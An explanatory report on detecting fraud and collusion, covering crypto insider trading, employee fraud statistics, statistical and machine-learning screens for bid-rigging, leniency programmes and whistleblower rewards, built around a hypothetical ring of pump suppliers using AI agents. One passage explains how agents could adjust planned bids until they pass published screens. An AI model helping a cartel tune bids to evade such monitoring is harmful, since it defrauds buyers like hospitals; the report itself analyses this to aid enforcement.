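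Insider trading is harder to recognise because the transfer is an ordinary purchase. A token's price often jumps when a large exchange announces that it will list the token for trading. Ester Félez-Viñas and colleagues estimated in 2022 that insiders had bought tokens ahead of 10–25% of new listings on Coinbase, a large American exchange. In April 2022 a Twitter user noticed an account that had bought hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens about a day before Coinbase said it might list them. Prosecutors charged Ishan Wahi, a Coinbase manager, with tipping off his brother and a friend since June 2021, which had earned them about $1.5 million. Wahi pleaded guilty and received two years in prison. The blockchain had recorded the purchases for ten months, but it did not record the buyers' names or the tips.

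An employee of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital art, bought works shortly before they appeared on its homepage, and members of the public traced his trades. An American appeals court overturned his conviction in 2025 because the jury instructions had allowed a conviction for merely unethical conduct. As with LIBOR, a better record would not have settled the dispute, which was about the law.

Criminals still use public blockchains on a large scale. Chainalysis estimated that illicit accounts received at least $154 billion in 2025, far more than the year before, mainly because of payments to parties under international sanctions. Many of those parties have little to fear from being discovered, because the governments that imposed the sanctions can't arrest them.

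Tracing money is also easier than getting it back. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could follow 69% of the money and had lost track of 28%, but less than 4% had been frozen. Because the record is permanent, though, investigators can keep tracing the money for years. In 2022 American authorities seized about 94,000 of the roughly 120,000 bitcoins that a hacker had taken from another exchange, Bitfinex, in 2016.

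### Fraud by employees

Most fraud is less exotic. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds that people committed against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Losses were much larger when several people took part:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
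| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The ACFE suggests that people who work together can evade controls more easily. Many controls rely on one employee checking another's work, or on comparing the company's books with a supplier's. The median loss was $200,000 when the perpetrators included other employees, $240,000 when they included a supplier and $372,000 when they included a customer. But larger frauds may need more people, so these figures don't prove that collusion caused the larger losses.

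The typical case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. About a third of the tips came from outside the organisation, mostly from customers and suppliers. Automated monitoring of transactions exposed only about 3% of the frauds, and external auditors about 2%. The frauds that automated monitoring caught had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 18 months for those external auditors caught. Automated monitoring may find frauds sooner, or it may be better at catching frauds that are easy to notice early.

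The sample is not random. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated in the previous 20 months or so, and only if the investigation was complete and had identified the culprits with reasonable certainty. Like the cartel data, the sample leaves out rings that nobody discovered. The victims also differ from those of a ring of principals. Internal auditors and managers made 28% of the detections, but such staff have little reason to look when their own employer belongs to the ring.

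### Who would lose from a false entry

Chile's invoices worked better than Ecuador's, even though the Ecuadorian tax authority could read its invoices without an audit. The difference lies in the people who knew whether an entry was true. A real buyer knows what it paid and loses money if the invoice states less. A ghost firm's client also knows the truth, but gains from the lie. The other records differ in the same way:

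| Record | What matters | Who knows it | Who among them loses if it is false or hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice between two real firms | The price paid | Seller and buyer | The buyer if the invoice is too low, the seller if it is too high |
| Ghost firm's invoice | Whether a sale took place | Ghost and client | Nobody |
| LIBOR answer | Whether the bank believes it | The submitter, perhaps the trader | Nobody |
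| Wash trade | Whether one person is behind both accounts | That person | Nobody |
| Purchase before a listing | Whether the buyer had a tip | Buyer and informant | Nobody |

A record is a good check on fraud when someone who would lose from the fraud also knows the fact in question, and when an authority will act on a complaint or a mismatch. Opposed interests between the two sides of a transaction are not enough. Whoever sold tokens to Wahi's brother lost money by selling too early, but did not know that the buyer had more information.

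By this test, the hospital's log of pump purchases should be reliable about prices and deliveries. If A records 400 pumps and delivers 380, the hospital can count the pumps and has already paid for the missing 20. The log fails the test on whether the bids were independent, because only A, B and C know about their agreement and all three gain from hiding it.

Lawmakers can sometimes create opposing interests between trading partners that had none. Ecuador's notices did this by making clients pay the tax they had avoided with ghost firms' invoices. In the European Union, a buyer loses its VAT deduction if it knew or should have known that its purchase was part of a fraud, so buying cheap phones from an unknown trader becomes risky. A scheme for agents could likewise make a company liable for a false record that its agent countersigned, if a reasonable check would have exposed it. Such rules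 also burden honest companies, which must investigate their trading partners and may refuse to deal with new ones. This kind of rule would do little against A, B and C, who already face penalties for their agreement. To set them against each other, an authority would have to offer one of them something for informing on the other two.

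## Searching records for signs of collusion

The hospital can't complain about an agreement it doesn't know of, so the authority may have to look for traces of it in the bids. It can use a screen, which is a statistical test for patterns typical of collusion in prices, bids or transactions. COMCO, the Swiss competition authority, began developing screens in 2008. According to its note for the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022), it did so because whistleblowers were rare, complaints from outsiders often contained too little evidence to open a case, and most firms that confessed did so only after a case had opened.

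### Patterns in rigged bids

When suppliers compete, each sets a price from its own costs, so the bids spread out. When they collude, those who plan to lose add a little to the agreed winning price, which leaves the bids closer together than usual. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean, measures this spread.

Colluding losers also keep a safe distance from the winner, so that nobody wins by mistake, but they have no reason to keep their distance from each other. The relative distance captures this:

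(*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *s*

where *b*₁ is the lowest bid, *b*₂ the second lowest and *s* the standard deviation of the losing bids.

The table shows the results of both screens on six invented pump tenders, with bids in thousands of euros. The suppliers competed for the first three tenders and rigged the last three. A won the first rigged tender at €1.2 million.

| Tender | A | B | C | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
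|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,150 | 7.5% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1,060 | 990 | 1,130 | 6.6% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1,010 | 1,120 | 1,020 | 5.8% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,255 | 1,265 | 2.8% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 1,260 | 1,210 | 1,280 | 2.9% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1,265 | 1,280 | 1,205 | 3.2% | 5.7 |

In tender 4, the mean bid is €1.24 million and the standard deviation is €35,000, so the coefficient of variation is 2.8%. The gap between A and B is €55,000 and the standard deviation of the two losing bids is about €7,100, so the relative distance is 7.8. An authority that flags tenders with a coefficient of variation below 5% and a relative distance above 1 would flag exactly the last three. The relative distance alone would also flag tender 2, where the bidding was honest.

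A third screen tests for rotation. A, B and C won the last three tenders in turn, but that is weak evidence of collusion, since three equally strong competitors would win one each 22% of the time. If the same order repeated over nine tenders, the probability of such a pattern arising by chance would be only 0.03%. Even then, the rotation may be innocent, because a supplier still busy with last year's contract may have to charge more for the next one.

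Other screens examine who trades with whom. For each sale, the authority draws an arrow from the seller to the buyer, then has a computer search for loops. If A sells a security to B, B sells it to C and C sells it back to A within a few days, all three hold what they started with, but the records show three sales. Victor and Weintraud found wash trades on the early cryptocurrency exchanges by looking for linked accounts whose holdings barely changed after a series of trades. To find a VAT carousel, the authority has to trace the goods, which requires invoices from every country on the route. Some loops are harmless, for example when wholesalers sell surplus stock back and forth.

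### Accuracy on known cartels

*Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2019) uses data from 584 Swiss tenders, mostly for road building. Four cartels had rigged 299 of them. The other 285 were competitive and took place after the cartels had collapsed or an investigation had begun. The coefficient of variation averaged 3.4% in the rigged tenders and 8.1% in the competitive ones. The relative distance averaged 2.7 and 0.8, respectively.

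Huber and Imhof trained two machine-learning models to estimate the probability of collusion from ten such measures. They trained the models on three quarters of the tenders, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Both models classified 84% of the tenders correctly. The one that averages several algorithms missed 17% of the rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 15% of the competitive ones. When they trained this model on three of the cartels and tested it on the fourth, it still classified 85% of the tenders correctly, but wrongly flagged a quarter of the competitive ones.

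Detection was easier in these rigged tenders because every bidder belonged to the cartel. An honest outsider's bid can hide the pattern, so *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) also calculates screens for subgroups of the bidders. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (Imhof and Wallimann, 2021) classifies groups of firms instead of tenders. Its classifications were correct for 90% of the groups in Swiss, Japanese and Italian data.

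### Bids that a competing firm would not make

Economists who studied public works in Japan asked which bids make no sense for a competing firm, instead of learning from proven cartels.

*Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) examined about 42,000 auctions worth some $40 billion. In these auctions, if every bid exceeds a secret maximum price, the firms bid again. When the two lowest bids in the first round are almost equal, either firm should have a fair chance of being lowest in the second, but if the firms are colluding, the chosen winner stays lowest. The paper identifies more than 1,000 firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition and which had won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total.

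Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bid in about 7,000 city auctions and 78,000 national ones. If a firm's closest rival always bids at least 4% more, the firm could raise all its bids by 3% and win just as often. More generally, a firm gives up money if it could raise its bids by 1% and lose less than 1% of its wins. A competing firm would raise them, but a colluding group may leave the gap to make sure that its chosen firm wins. The test needs no data on firms' costs and works even if the firms know a lot about one another.

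Near-ties also help separate suspicious rotation from innocent rotation. In a competitive auction, who wins a near-tie is almost a matter of luck, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have similar histories. Kawai, Nakabayashi, Ortner and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to school milk contracts in Ohio and municipal contracts in Japan. In the collusive milk auctions, narrow winners were more likely than narrow losers to have held the contract the year before. The other milk auctions showed no clear difference, even though there were more than ten times as many of them.

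Nobody knows how many of the firms flagged in Japan really colluded, so these tests have no accuracy rate comparable to the Swiss 84%.

An early screen of LIBOR shows how much a test can miss. In *Libor manipulation?* (2012), Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues compared LIBOR with other short-term rates, and each bank's answers with market measures of its risk. They found some odd answers from individual banks, but concluded that the evidence did not fit effective manipulation of the rate's overall level. The traders' requests moved LIBOR far too little to show up in such a comparison. Connor Snider and Thomas Youle (2010) had more success by asking what a bank would gain. Since the four lowest answers didn't count, a bank that wanted a lower LIBOR had little reason to answer far below the cut-off, and Snider and Youle found that answers bunched around it.

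### Why most flags can be wrong

About half of the tenders in Huber and Imhof's data were rigged, but an authority that screens a whole economy will mostly be looking at markets without collusion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a screen catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags about 43 collusive markets and 95 others, so only about 31% of the flags are correct.

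A rate of 5% is plausible. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto (2022) estimate in *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions* that at least about 5% of Indonesia's electronic procurement auctions were not competitive. Using the same test, they found no clear evidence of collusion in Georgia, Mongolia, Malta or California.

A stricter screen would still flag more innocent markets than guilty ones. When Huber and Imhof raised the predicted probability of collusion needed to flag a tender from 50% to 70%, the false alarm rate fell to about 10%, but the models missed about 30% of the rigged tenders. At these error rates, the authority would flag 35 guilty markets and 95 innocent ones.

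A second screen helps more if its errors are unrelated to the first screen's. In that case, with the original error rates, applying it to the flagged markets would leave about 36 guilty and 10 innocent ones, so almost 80% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two screens that both measure the spread of the same bids will tend to make the same errors, so the second should use different evidence, such as who won or who bid together.

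Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, faced this problem when they screened more than 4,000 Japanese construction firms. In these auctions, the contract went to the firm with the best ratio of quality to price. If firms compete, narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. With a standard cut-off, 15% of the firms failed this test, compared with the 5% that would fail by chance if all were honest, so up to a third of the flags could have been wrong. After adding a second test and inspecting each firm's data by eye, they kept only the 240 clearest cases and estimated that fewer than 2% of these were mistakes. Such a strict screen probably misses many guilty firms.

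### From a flag to an accusation

COMCO's case in the canton of St. Gallen began with a screen of road-building contracts, which used no prior information about collusion. *Screening for Bid-rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2017) describes the method. COMCO first flagged tenders with a low coefficient of variation and a high relative distance. It then checked whether the same firms kept appearing in them, and found a cluster in one region. Finally, it studied how these firms bid against each other and found signs of rotation, with no innocent explanation in the local market.

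COMCO opened an investigation in 2013 and penalised the firms in 2016, though four appealed. It found every firm in the cluster guilty, along with two that the screen had missed because they had submitted few bids or none. The result is impressive, but it is only one case.

According to *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022), statistics alone can't support a prosecution, but they can help an authority obtain a warrant. In the pump case, the authority should first check for innocent causes, such as a shortage of parts that raised everyone's costs. If it finds none, it can search the sales directors' phones and emails and ask the model vendor for the agents' instructions. It has to keep the screening secret until then, because a ring that learns of it may destroy evidence. Before any finding of guilt, the suppliers should see the calculation and have a chance to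 explain their bids.

Ortner and colleagues report that by 2022 the competition authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were using screens. But COMCO, the Swiss authority, told the OECD that it did not screen systematically, partly because many procurement offices sent their records on paper. It mostly used screens to check suspicions that buyers or customers had already raised.

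### Rings that know the test

COMCO decided to publish its method. It expected publication to deter collusion and encourage buyers to run the screens themselves, and judged that these benefits outweighed the risk that rings would learn to evade the screens.

Agents make evasion easier, because they can run the published screens on planned bids and adjust the bids until they pass. If A bids €1.2 million, B €1.23 million and C €1.38 million, the coefficient of variation is 7.6% and the relative distance is 0.3, both typical of honest tenders. The losing bids don't affect the price, so adjusting them costs the ring nothing.

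Passing a test for variation in bids costs the ring money if the hospital sets a maximum price. With a maximum of €1.3 million, the ring would like A to win at just under that. But if the authority flags every tender with a coefficient of variation below 5%, the losers can't bid high enough to create the necessary spread, so A has to come down to about €1.19 million. The ring's gain falls from about €300,000 to €190,000. Even that requires B to bid only slightly more than A. If the suppliers keep settling such near-ties in an agreed order, they may fail the test for rotation.

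Ortner and colleagues prove a similar result for two firms with equal costs and a maximum price. A test for close bids sometimes forces the firms to lower the winning bid. The lower profit makes the ring collapse if the firms were only just patient enough to collude, but the proof doesn't show that more patient firms would stop. Ortner and colleagues also found few close bids and few winning bids near the maximum price in about 400 auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura. This pattern fits a ring avoiding a test for close bids, but a ring that uses a mediator to coordinate its bids could also produce it.

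Ortner and colleagues show that a badly chosen screen can even hold together a ring that would otherwise fail. Suppose the authority investigates all the suppliers whenever the winning price drops suddenly. If B undercuts A and C, the resulting price war triggers an investigation that also hurts B. Fear of that investigation keeps B in the ring. Ortner and colleagues recommend tests that a firm that competes will almost certainly pass, given enough data, whatever the other firms do. A member can then leave the ring and compete without fear of the screen.

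An experiment by Kawai and Nakabayashi suggests how firms adapt when they learn about a test. In February 2019 they wrote to 107 of their 240 suspicious firms, explaining the test and enclosing each firm's own results. Among the firms that had failed the comparison of narrow winners and losers, the price difference then shrank from 2% to 0.3%, compared with a fall from 1.9% to 1.4% among similar firms that received no letter. But winning bids stayed at about 95% of the maximum price. Losers began bidding above the maximum more often, which guaranteed that they would lose. The evidence is limited, since a second test showed no clear effect, but it suggests that the firms kept colluding and changed only what the letter had described. Kawai and Nakabayashi point out that bidding above the maximum is much like not bidding at all, which is a familiar sign of collusion.

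### What agents' logs would add

A shared log would solve COMCO's problem with paper records, and it could contain more than prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends recording every bid, the timestamped messages between agents, and whatever the agents read from or write to shared memory. An authority could then notice that B's agent always bids seconds after A's, or that all three suppliers changed their agents' instructions on the same day. The instructions would probably be the most revealing, but ATI's log entries don't include them.

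Agents also create a new kind of false alarm. As Tomašev and colleagues note, many agents may be copies of a single model. If A, B and C each give the same model the same public data on costs, the model may suggest similar prices to all three without any agreement between them, and the low variance in their prices would look like collusion. Idowu and colleagues consider such correlation the fundamental difficulty in monitoring agents, but they don't measure how often it occurs. A ring could also choose a common model on purpose, so that its members could blame the model for their similar prices.

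If suppliers say their bids are similar because they use the same model, an investigator with a record of the model version can test this excuse. The investigator runs that version many times with each supplier's own costs and an instruction to compete. If the resulting bids typically have a coefficient of variation of 3%, then 2.8% in a real tender isn't suspicious, but if 7% is typical, the shared model doesn't explain the similarity. This test only works if the vendor still has the old version and the suppliers report their costs honestly.

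The test for missing close bids should work better with shared models, because it allows for firms with similar information. But it relies on competing firms not repeatedly passing up easy profits. An agent with a crude instruction, such as "add 10% to our costs", might pass them up and fail the test without colluding.

COMCO considers screens less suitable for industries where it has no earlier cases, because it doesn't know what collusion or competition looks like there. Many uses of agents have no such benchmark yet. Such screens also need repeated behaviour, so they would do little against officials who use agents to seize power once.

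### Who should hold the data

A's own log shows only that A won some tenders and lost others, which is also true of honest suppliers. Even the hospital's records may not be enough. If A always wins at one hospital, B at a second and C at a third, none of the hospitals will see any rotation, so someone has to combine the bids from all three.

The competition authority is the best candidate, because it can demand the documents behind a suspicious bid and, unlike the suppliers, won't use the data to catch ring members who break the ring's agreement. D could store the data, but it shouldn't set the thresholds for flagging if the suppliers pay it. Pooled records could also expose the faulty pump component, because sorting complaints from every hospital by component might show that pumps with this part fail more often.

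Authorities in different countries may not be allowed to exchange confidential bids. COMCO hopes to avoid this problem by having each authority train the same algorithm on its own data and send only the results to a coordinator. The coordinator combines them and returns an improved version, and the process repeats. This would give each country a better screen, but it wouldn't reveal suppliers who take turns winning across borders, because no authority would see the whole sequence of winners. To detect them, the authorities would have to share at least the bidders' names and the tender results.

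## Getting an insider to report

The three sales directors know everything the authority is searching for, and leniency gives their companies a reason to disclose it by reducing or waiving the punishment for a company that reports the others. *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders* (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013) reports that one firm avoided its entire fine through leniency for 54% of the 101 products in the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2001 to 2012. JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* notes that in 2025 applications for immunity or leniency started all three British cartel cases and two of the Commission's three.

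### The race to confess

In a hypothetical ring of two firms, A and B, each pays €10 million if the authority convicts them. If it doesn't, each expects to earn another €3 million from colluding. If either firm reports, the collusion ends and the authority convicts both, but the first to report pays nothing. If both report at the same time, each has an even chance of counting as first, so each expects to pay €5 million.

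Suppose that without a report the chance of conviction is 10% while nobody is investigating and 50% once an investigation has opened. A can then expect the following, in millions of euros:

| A's choice | B stays silent, no investigation | B stays silent, investigation open | B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | +1.7 | −3.5 | −10 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The first figure is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7. Once an investigation is open, A does better by reporting, regardless of what B does. The same is true of B, so both hurry to report first. Without leniency, the firm that reported would pay €10 million like the other, so neither would report.

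Before an investigation, A prefers to stay silent as long as it trusts B to do the same. If *r* is the chance that B reports, silence is worth 1.7 × (1 − *r*) − 10*r* to A, and reporting is worth −5*r*. A should therefore report if it thinks *r* is above about 25%.

Better records lower that threshold. In the earlier deterrence example, perfect records gave a 16% chance of conviction a year. At that rate, silence is worth only €0.9 million if B keeps quiet, and A should report if it puts *r* above about 16%. A log can therefore make ring members more worried that others will report, even if it rarely exposes a ring by itself.

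Leniency has to cover the punishment the insider fears. A competition authority can waive its own fine for the pump suppliers, but it usually can't promise the makers of the faulty component that nobody will prosecute them for the deaths. If officials seized power with the help of agents, no independent authority would remain to make such an offer.

### When firms confess

Marshall and colleagues interviewed American defence lawyers who had taken companies through the process. They estimate from these interviews that 80–90% of US applications come after the Department of Justice has opened an investigation. The department keeps applications confidential, so the estimate can't be checked against an official count.

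The lawyers described two different routes. Before an investigation, an application usually starts with an employee who overhears something, or recognises it after a training course, and tells the company's lawyer. If outside lawyers confirm the suspicion, the board weighs confessing against the chance that nobody finds out within five years, after which the company's legal liability ends. There is normally no race to confess, because the other members don't know that anything has happened.

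After an investigation opens, the firms tend to receive subpoenas on the same day. Each firm's lawyers ask whether leniency is still available and start looking for evidence against their own client, knowing the other firms' lawyers are doing the same.

European records show less sign of firms racing to report. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, found that 54% of 338 applications to the European Commission came after an investigation had opened. Applications within one cartel were 32 weeks apart on average. Opening an investigation did not raise the rate of applications in the same market, but it did in other markets where one of the same firms was colluding, so investigating one cartel might prompt a confession about another.

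If the American estimate is roughly right, leniency there does more to help prove cartels than to bring them under suspicion. But the terms of the offer seem to matter. In 2002 the Commission began to guarantee full immunity to the first firm that reported a cartel before an investigation. The share of detected cartels in which it received an early application then nearly tripled from 24%.

### Conflicting evidence on deterrence

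A large number of confessions doesn't prove that leniency reduces collusion, because the number of cartels could also be growing. Researchers have to infer the effect from cartels that authorities discovered.

The United States made leniency much more generous in 1993. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined all American cartel indictments and similar charges over 20 years and found that discoveries rose after the reform and later fell back. Miller concludes that this pattern is consistent with better detection, which would explain the rise, and better deterrence, which would leave fewer cartels to find.

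Brenner (2009), in *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program*, reached a less favourable result for the programme that the European Union started in 1996. Investigations became about a year and a half shorter, but Brenner found no sign that cartels had become less stable. This result and the more favourable one may both be correct, because Brenner's data end in 2003 and mostly describe the European programme when it was weaker, before it guaranteed immunity.

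Later work hasn't settled the matter. Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that the stronger American policy had no significant effect on how often cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer new ones.

In *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, Borrell, García and colleagues (2024) compared cartels that could apply for leniency with cartels that couldn't yet, which was possible because Spain introduced leniency 12 years after the European Union. Discovered cartels had lasted about twice as long in the first years of a programme, but only about half as long in the long run. We would expect this pattern if leniency first brings old, stable cartels to light and then makes new ones harder to sustain. Borrell and colleagues can't tell what happened to stable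 cartels that nobody has discovered.

### Experiments with students

In a laboratory, researchers can see every cartel, including those that escape detection. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome play in pairs as firms setting prices. Competition led to a price of 3 and a profit of 100 points each. The best collusive price was 9, which raised the profit to 180 points. Two players who agreed to discuss prices counted as a cartel. In the versions with a competition law, the computer detected an unreported cartel with a probability of 10% per round and fined each player 200 points.

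| Rules | Rounds with a cartel | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 96% | 4.9 |
| Fines only | 58% | 5.3 |
| Fines and leniency | 26% | 4.8 |
| Fines and rewards | 23% | 4.0 |

Leniency more than halved the presence of cartels compared with fines alone, but prices were about the same as with no antitrust law. The cartels that formed charged more and broke their agreements less often. Bigoni and colleagues think this was because players had learned that betrayal ends badly. After one player undercut the agreed price and secretly reported the cartel, the pair almost never colluded again, and both earned little.

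Rewards worked best. A player who reported alone received the other player's fine, and of the 120 cartels that formed, players reported 118 in the first round. Many of these players had apparently proposed a cartel so they could report it. A real reward programme has to discourage that, for example by refusing to pay whoever started the cartel.

Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021), in *The Leniency Rule Revisited*, made the setting more realistic and found no effect of leniency on cartels or prices. Their players could chat freely in every round without automatically breaking the law. In earlier experiments, players had to vote for illegal communication before they could talk at all, which may have exaggerated the effect of leniency. Another participant acted as the authority, read the chats during an inspection and set the fines, earning more by agreeing with a competition lawyer who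 judged the same chats later. Andres and colleagues can't tell which of their changes made the difference, and they had only 50 groups.

This result matters for rings that never spell out an agreement. If the pump suppliers' directors only complain to each other about low prices and then all instruct their agents to bid high, an insider has little evidence to hand over.

### When confessions crowd out investigations

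A firm confesses because it fears that the authority will convict it anyway. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, point out that many confessions can reduce this fear by taking up the authority's staff. In their model, as in the earlier deterrence calculation, the chance of a conviction is the product of the probabilities of several steps, and the last step, winning the case, becomes less likely as the caseload grows. Suppose the authority hears of 20% of cartels, investigates them all and wins 80% of the cases, so the chance of a conviction is 16%. If confessions keep its staff so busy that it wins only 40% of the cases against cartels in which no firm has confessed, that chance falls to 8%.

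Harrington and Chang show that a leniency programme can then increase the number of cartels even while it attracts many applications. This is more likely if confessions take a lot of work to process and penalties are low. In an earlier version, *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* (2012), they found that the programme hurts unstable cartels, whose members fear a race to confess. Members of stable cartels mainly fear ordinary investigations, so these cartels may last longer if investigations become weaker.

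Reliable logs could help here by making a confession quicker to check. If A says that the ring rigged 50 tenders, the authority can look up all the bids in D's log within minutes and spend its time on cases that nobody has confessed to.

Firms can also plan around leniency. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) models firms that decide in how many markets to collude. If investigations are rare, the firms may collude in every market, agree to confess together whenever an investigation opens, and resume colluding afterwards. Each then expects to pay only half the fine. In this model, leniency does not deter very patient firms and can even increase collusion.

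### The recent trend in applications

Leniency applications in OECD jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, with most of the drop coming before the pandemic, according to *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the OECD. They then partly recovered, reaching 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025). A later edition of the OECD's figures shows a 20% drop in 2024. These figures exclude the United States.

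Nobody knows what caused the fall. Cartels may have become rarer, or authorities may have relied so much on confessions that firms no longer feared being caught in other ways, as Harrington and Chang's model would predict. Lapenta also discusses damages claims, since a firm that confesses may escape the fine but still have to compensate its customers. An authority need not depend entirely on leniency. In Spain, leniency applications led to 36 of the authority's 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022.

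The pump ring should still face a credible threat of an ordinary investigation. In the example of A and B, a firm under investigation that trusts its partner would rather stay silent if the chance of conviction fell below 23%.

### Why many employees make a secret fragile

A company applies for leniency through its board, which often learns of the collusion only when an employee speaks up. Employees can also go straight to the authorities, and they may have proof.

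*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) models the possibility that an insider will report collusion. Employers report their employees' wages to the tax office, but an employer and its staff could agree to report less and share the saving. The model is meant to explain why this seems to happen rarely in large firms, even where audits are rare and penalties modest.

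A large firm can't run without accurate records of wages, sales and costs, and many employees have to use them. Any one of these employees can reveal the true figures to the tax office. An employee might do so out of resentment over a missed promotion, a new recruit might do so on principle, and someone else might do so by mistake. The records provide evidence for a claim that everyone else at the firm could otherwise deny.

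If each of *N* insiders independently exposes the fraud with probability *ε*, the chance that at least one does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴺ

Suppose exposure costs the firm and its staff the unpaid tax plus a penalty of *θ* times that tax. Evasion then pays only if *P* × (1 + *θ*) is less than 1. With a penalty equal to the tax (*θ* = 1), *P* must be below 50%. If *ε* is 2%, a firm can gain by cheating with 34 employees but not with 35.

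The chance that an insider will report is the best argument that records deter rings. It doesn't require an outsider to search the records, or anyone at the top to be honest. It also answers part of the objection that a log only contains what the ring puts into it, because a ring has to tell its own staff the truth about some things to function. For example, if B is supposed to lose this year's tender, somebody at B has to know not to order parts for the pumps.

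Evidence from Mexico supports the model. Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías found in *Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll Tax Compliance* (2020) that small firms understated wages more than large ones. After a pension reform tied workers' pensions more closely to their reported wages, understatement fell most among younger workers, who had the most to gain from correct reports.

The weak point is the assumption that insiders decide independently. If each of the 45 or more people involved in UBS's LIBOR requests had independently had a 2% chance of reporting each year, the chance of four years without a report would have been under 3%, yet it took newspaper articles to prompt an investigation. Where everyone in an office regards a practice as normal, 45 insiders may be little more likely than one to expose a ring.

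### Fewer insiders

AI agents can do much of the work that a ring used to need employees for. Rigging 50 tenders a year might once have involved 50 people across the three suppliers, including estimators, sales staff and clerks who prepared bids meant to lose. With agents, the three directors and two technicians might be enough.

| Insiders | Chance of exposure if each reports with probability 2% |
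|---|---|
| 50 | 64% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 5 | 10% |

The remaining five are also unlikely to be typical, since the directors have chosen them and can afford to pay them well. If each reports with a probability of only 0.5%, the chance of exposure falls to 2.5%. The records may be just as complete as before, but fewer people need to read them.

A scheme could add readers by requiring each supplier to let its finance, production and compliance staff read the instructions given to its agents. This doesn't conflict with keeping competitors out of D's log, because each company's staff would see only their own company's records. With 20 more readers, the chance of exposure rises from 10% to 40%, but only if the new readers check the instructions and can recognise an instruction to lose.

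The alternative is to make each insider more willing to report. If fifty people each have a 2% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With only five people, each would need about an 18% chance of reporting to match that.

### Paying and protecting people who report

Tips are already the most common way employers discover fraud, accounting for 43% of cases in the ACFE's survey. But someone who reports a ring may lose their career, and in most countries the law offers them protection without compensation for that risk.

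The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice began offering rewards in July 2025. Someone whose original information leads to a criminal fine of at least $1 million can receive 15–30% of it. The division runs the programme with the US Postal Service, whose legal powers it uses to make the payments, so the crime must have some connection to the Postal Service. People who coerced others into the scheme or clearly led it can't receive a reward. The first payment, in January 2026, was $1 million to a person who had reported an online used-car auction company. The company agreed to pay $3.28 million.

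For a pump ring with a fine of €50 million, a reward on this scale would be between €7.5 million and €15 million, enough to replace the earnings from most careers. Britain's competition authority caps its rewards at £250,000, which may not be enough. A large reward also puts pressure on the company, because A's board has to fear that one of its own employees, and not only B or C, will report first.

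Large rewards have drawbacks. An insider may wait for the fine to grow before reporting, and defence lawyers will tell a jury that the witness is testifying for money. Large rewards may also attract false accusations, though a signed log makes some of these accusations easy to refute.

The main rules that apply to employees of ring members and AI companies at the end of 2026 differ a good deal:

| Rule | Who can use it | What they can report | Reward |
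|---|---|---|---|
| US Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act (2020) | Employees, contractors and agents of any company | Price-fixing, bid-rigging and similar crimes | None |
| US Antitrust Division programme (2025) | Individuals other than leaders of the scheme | Antitrust crimes with a link to the Postal Service | 15–30% of the fine |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | None |
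| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of many EU laws, including competition law and, since August 2026, the AI Act | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed in the US Congress in May 2025) | Employees and contractors of AI companies | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law and serious dangers to the public | None |

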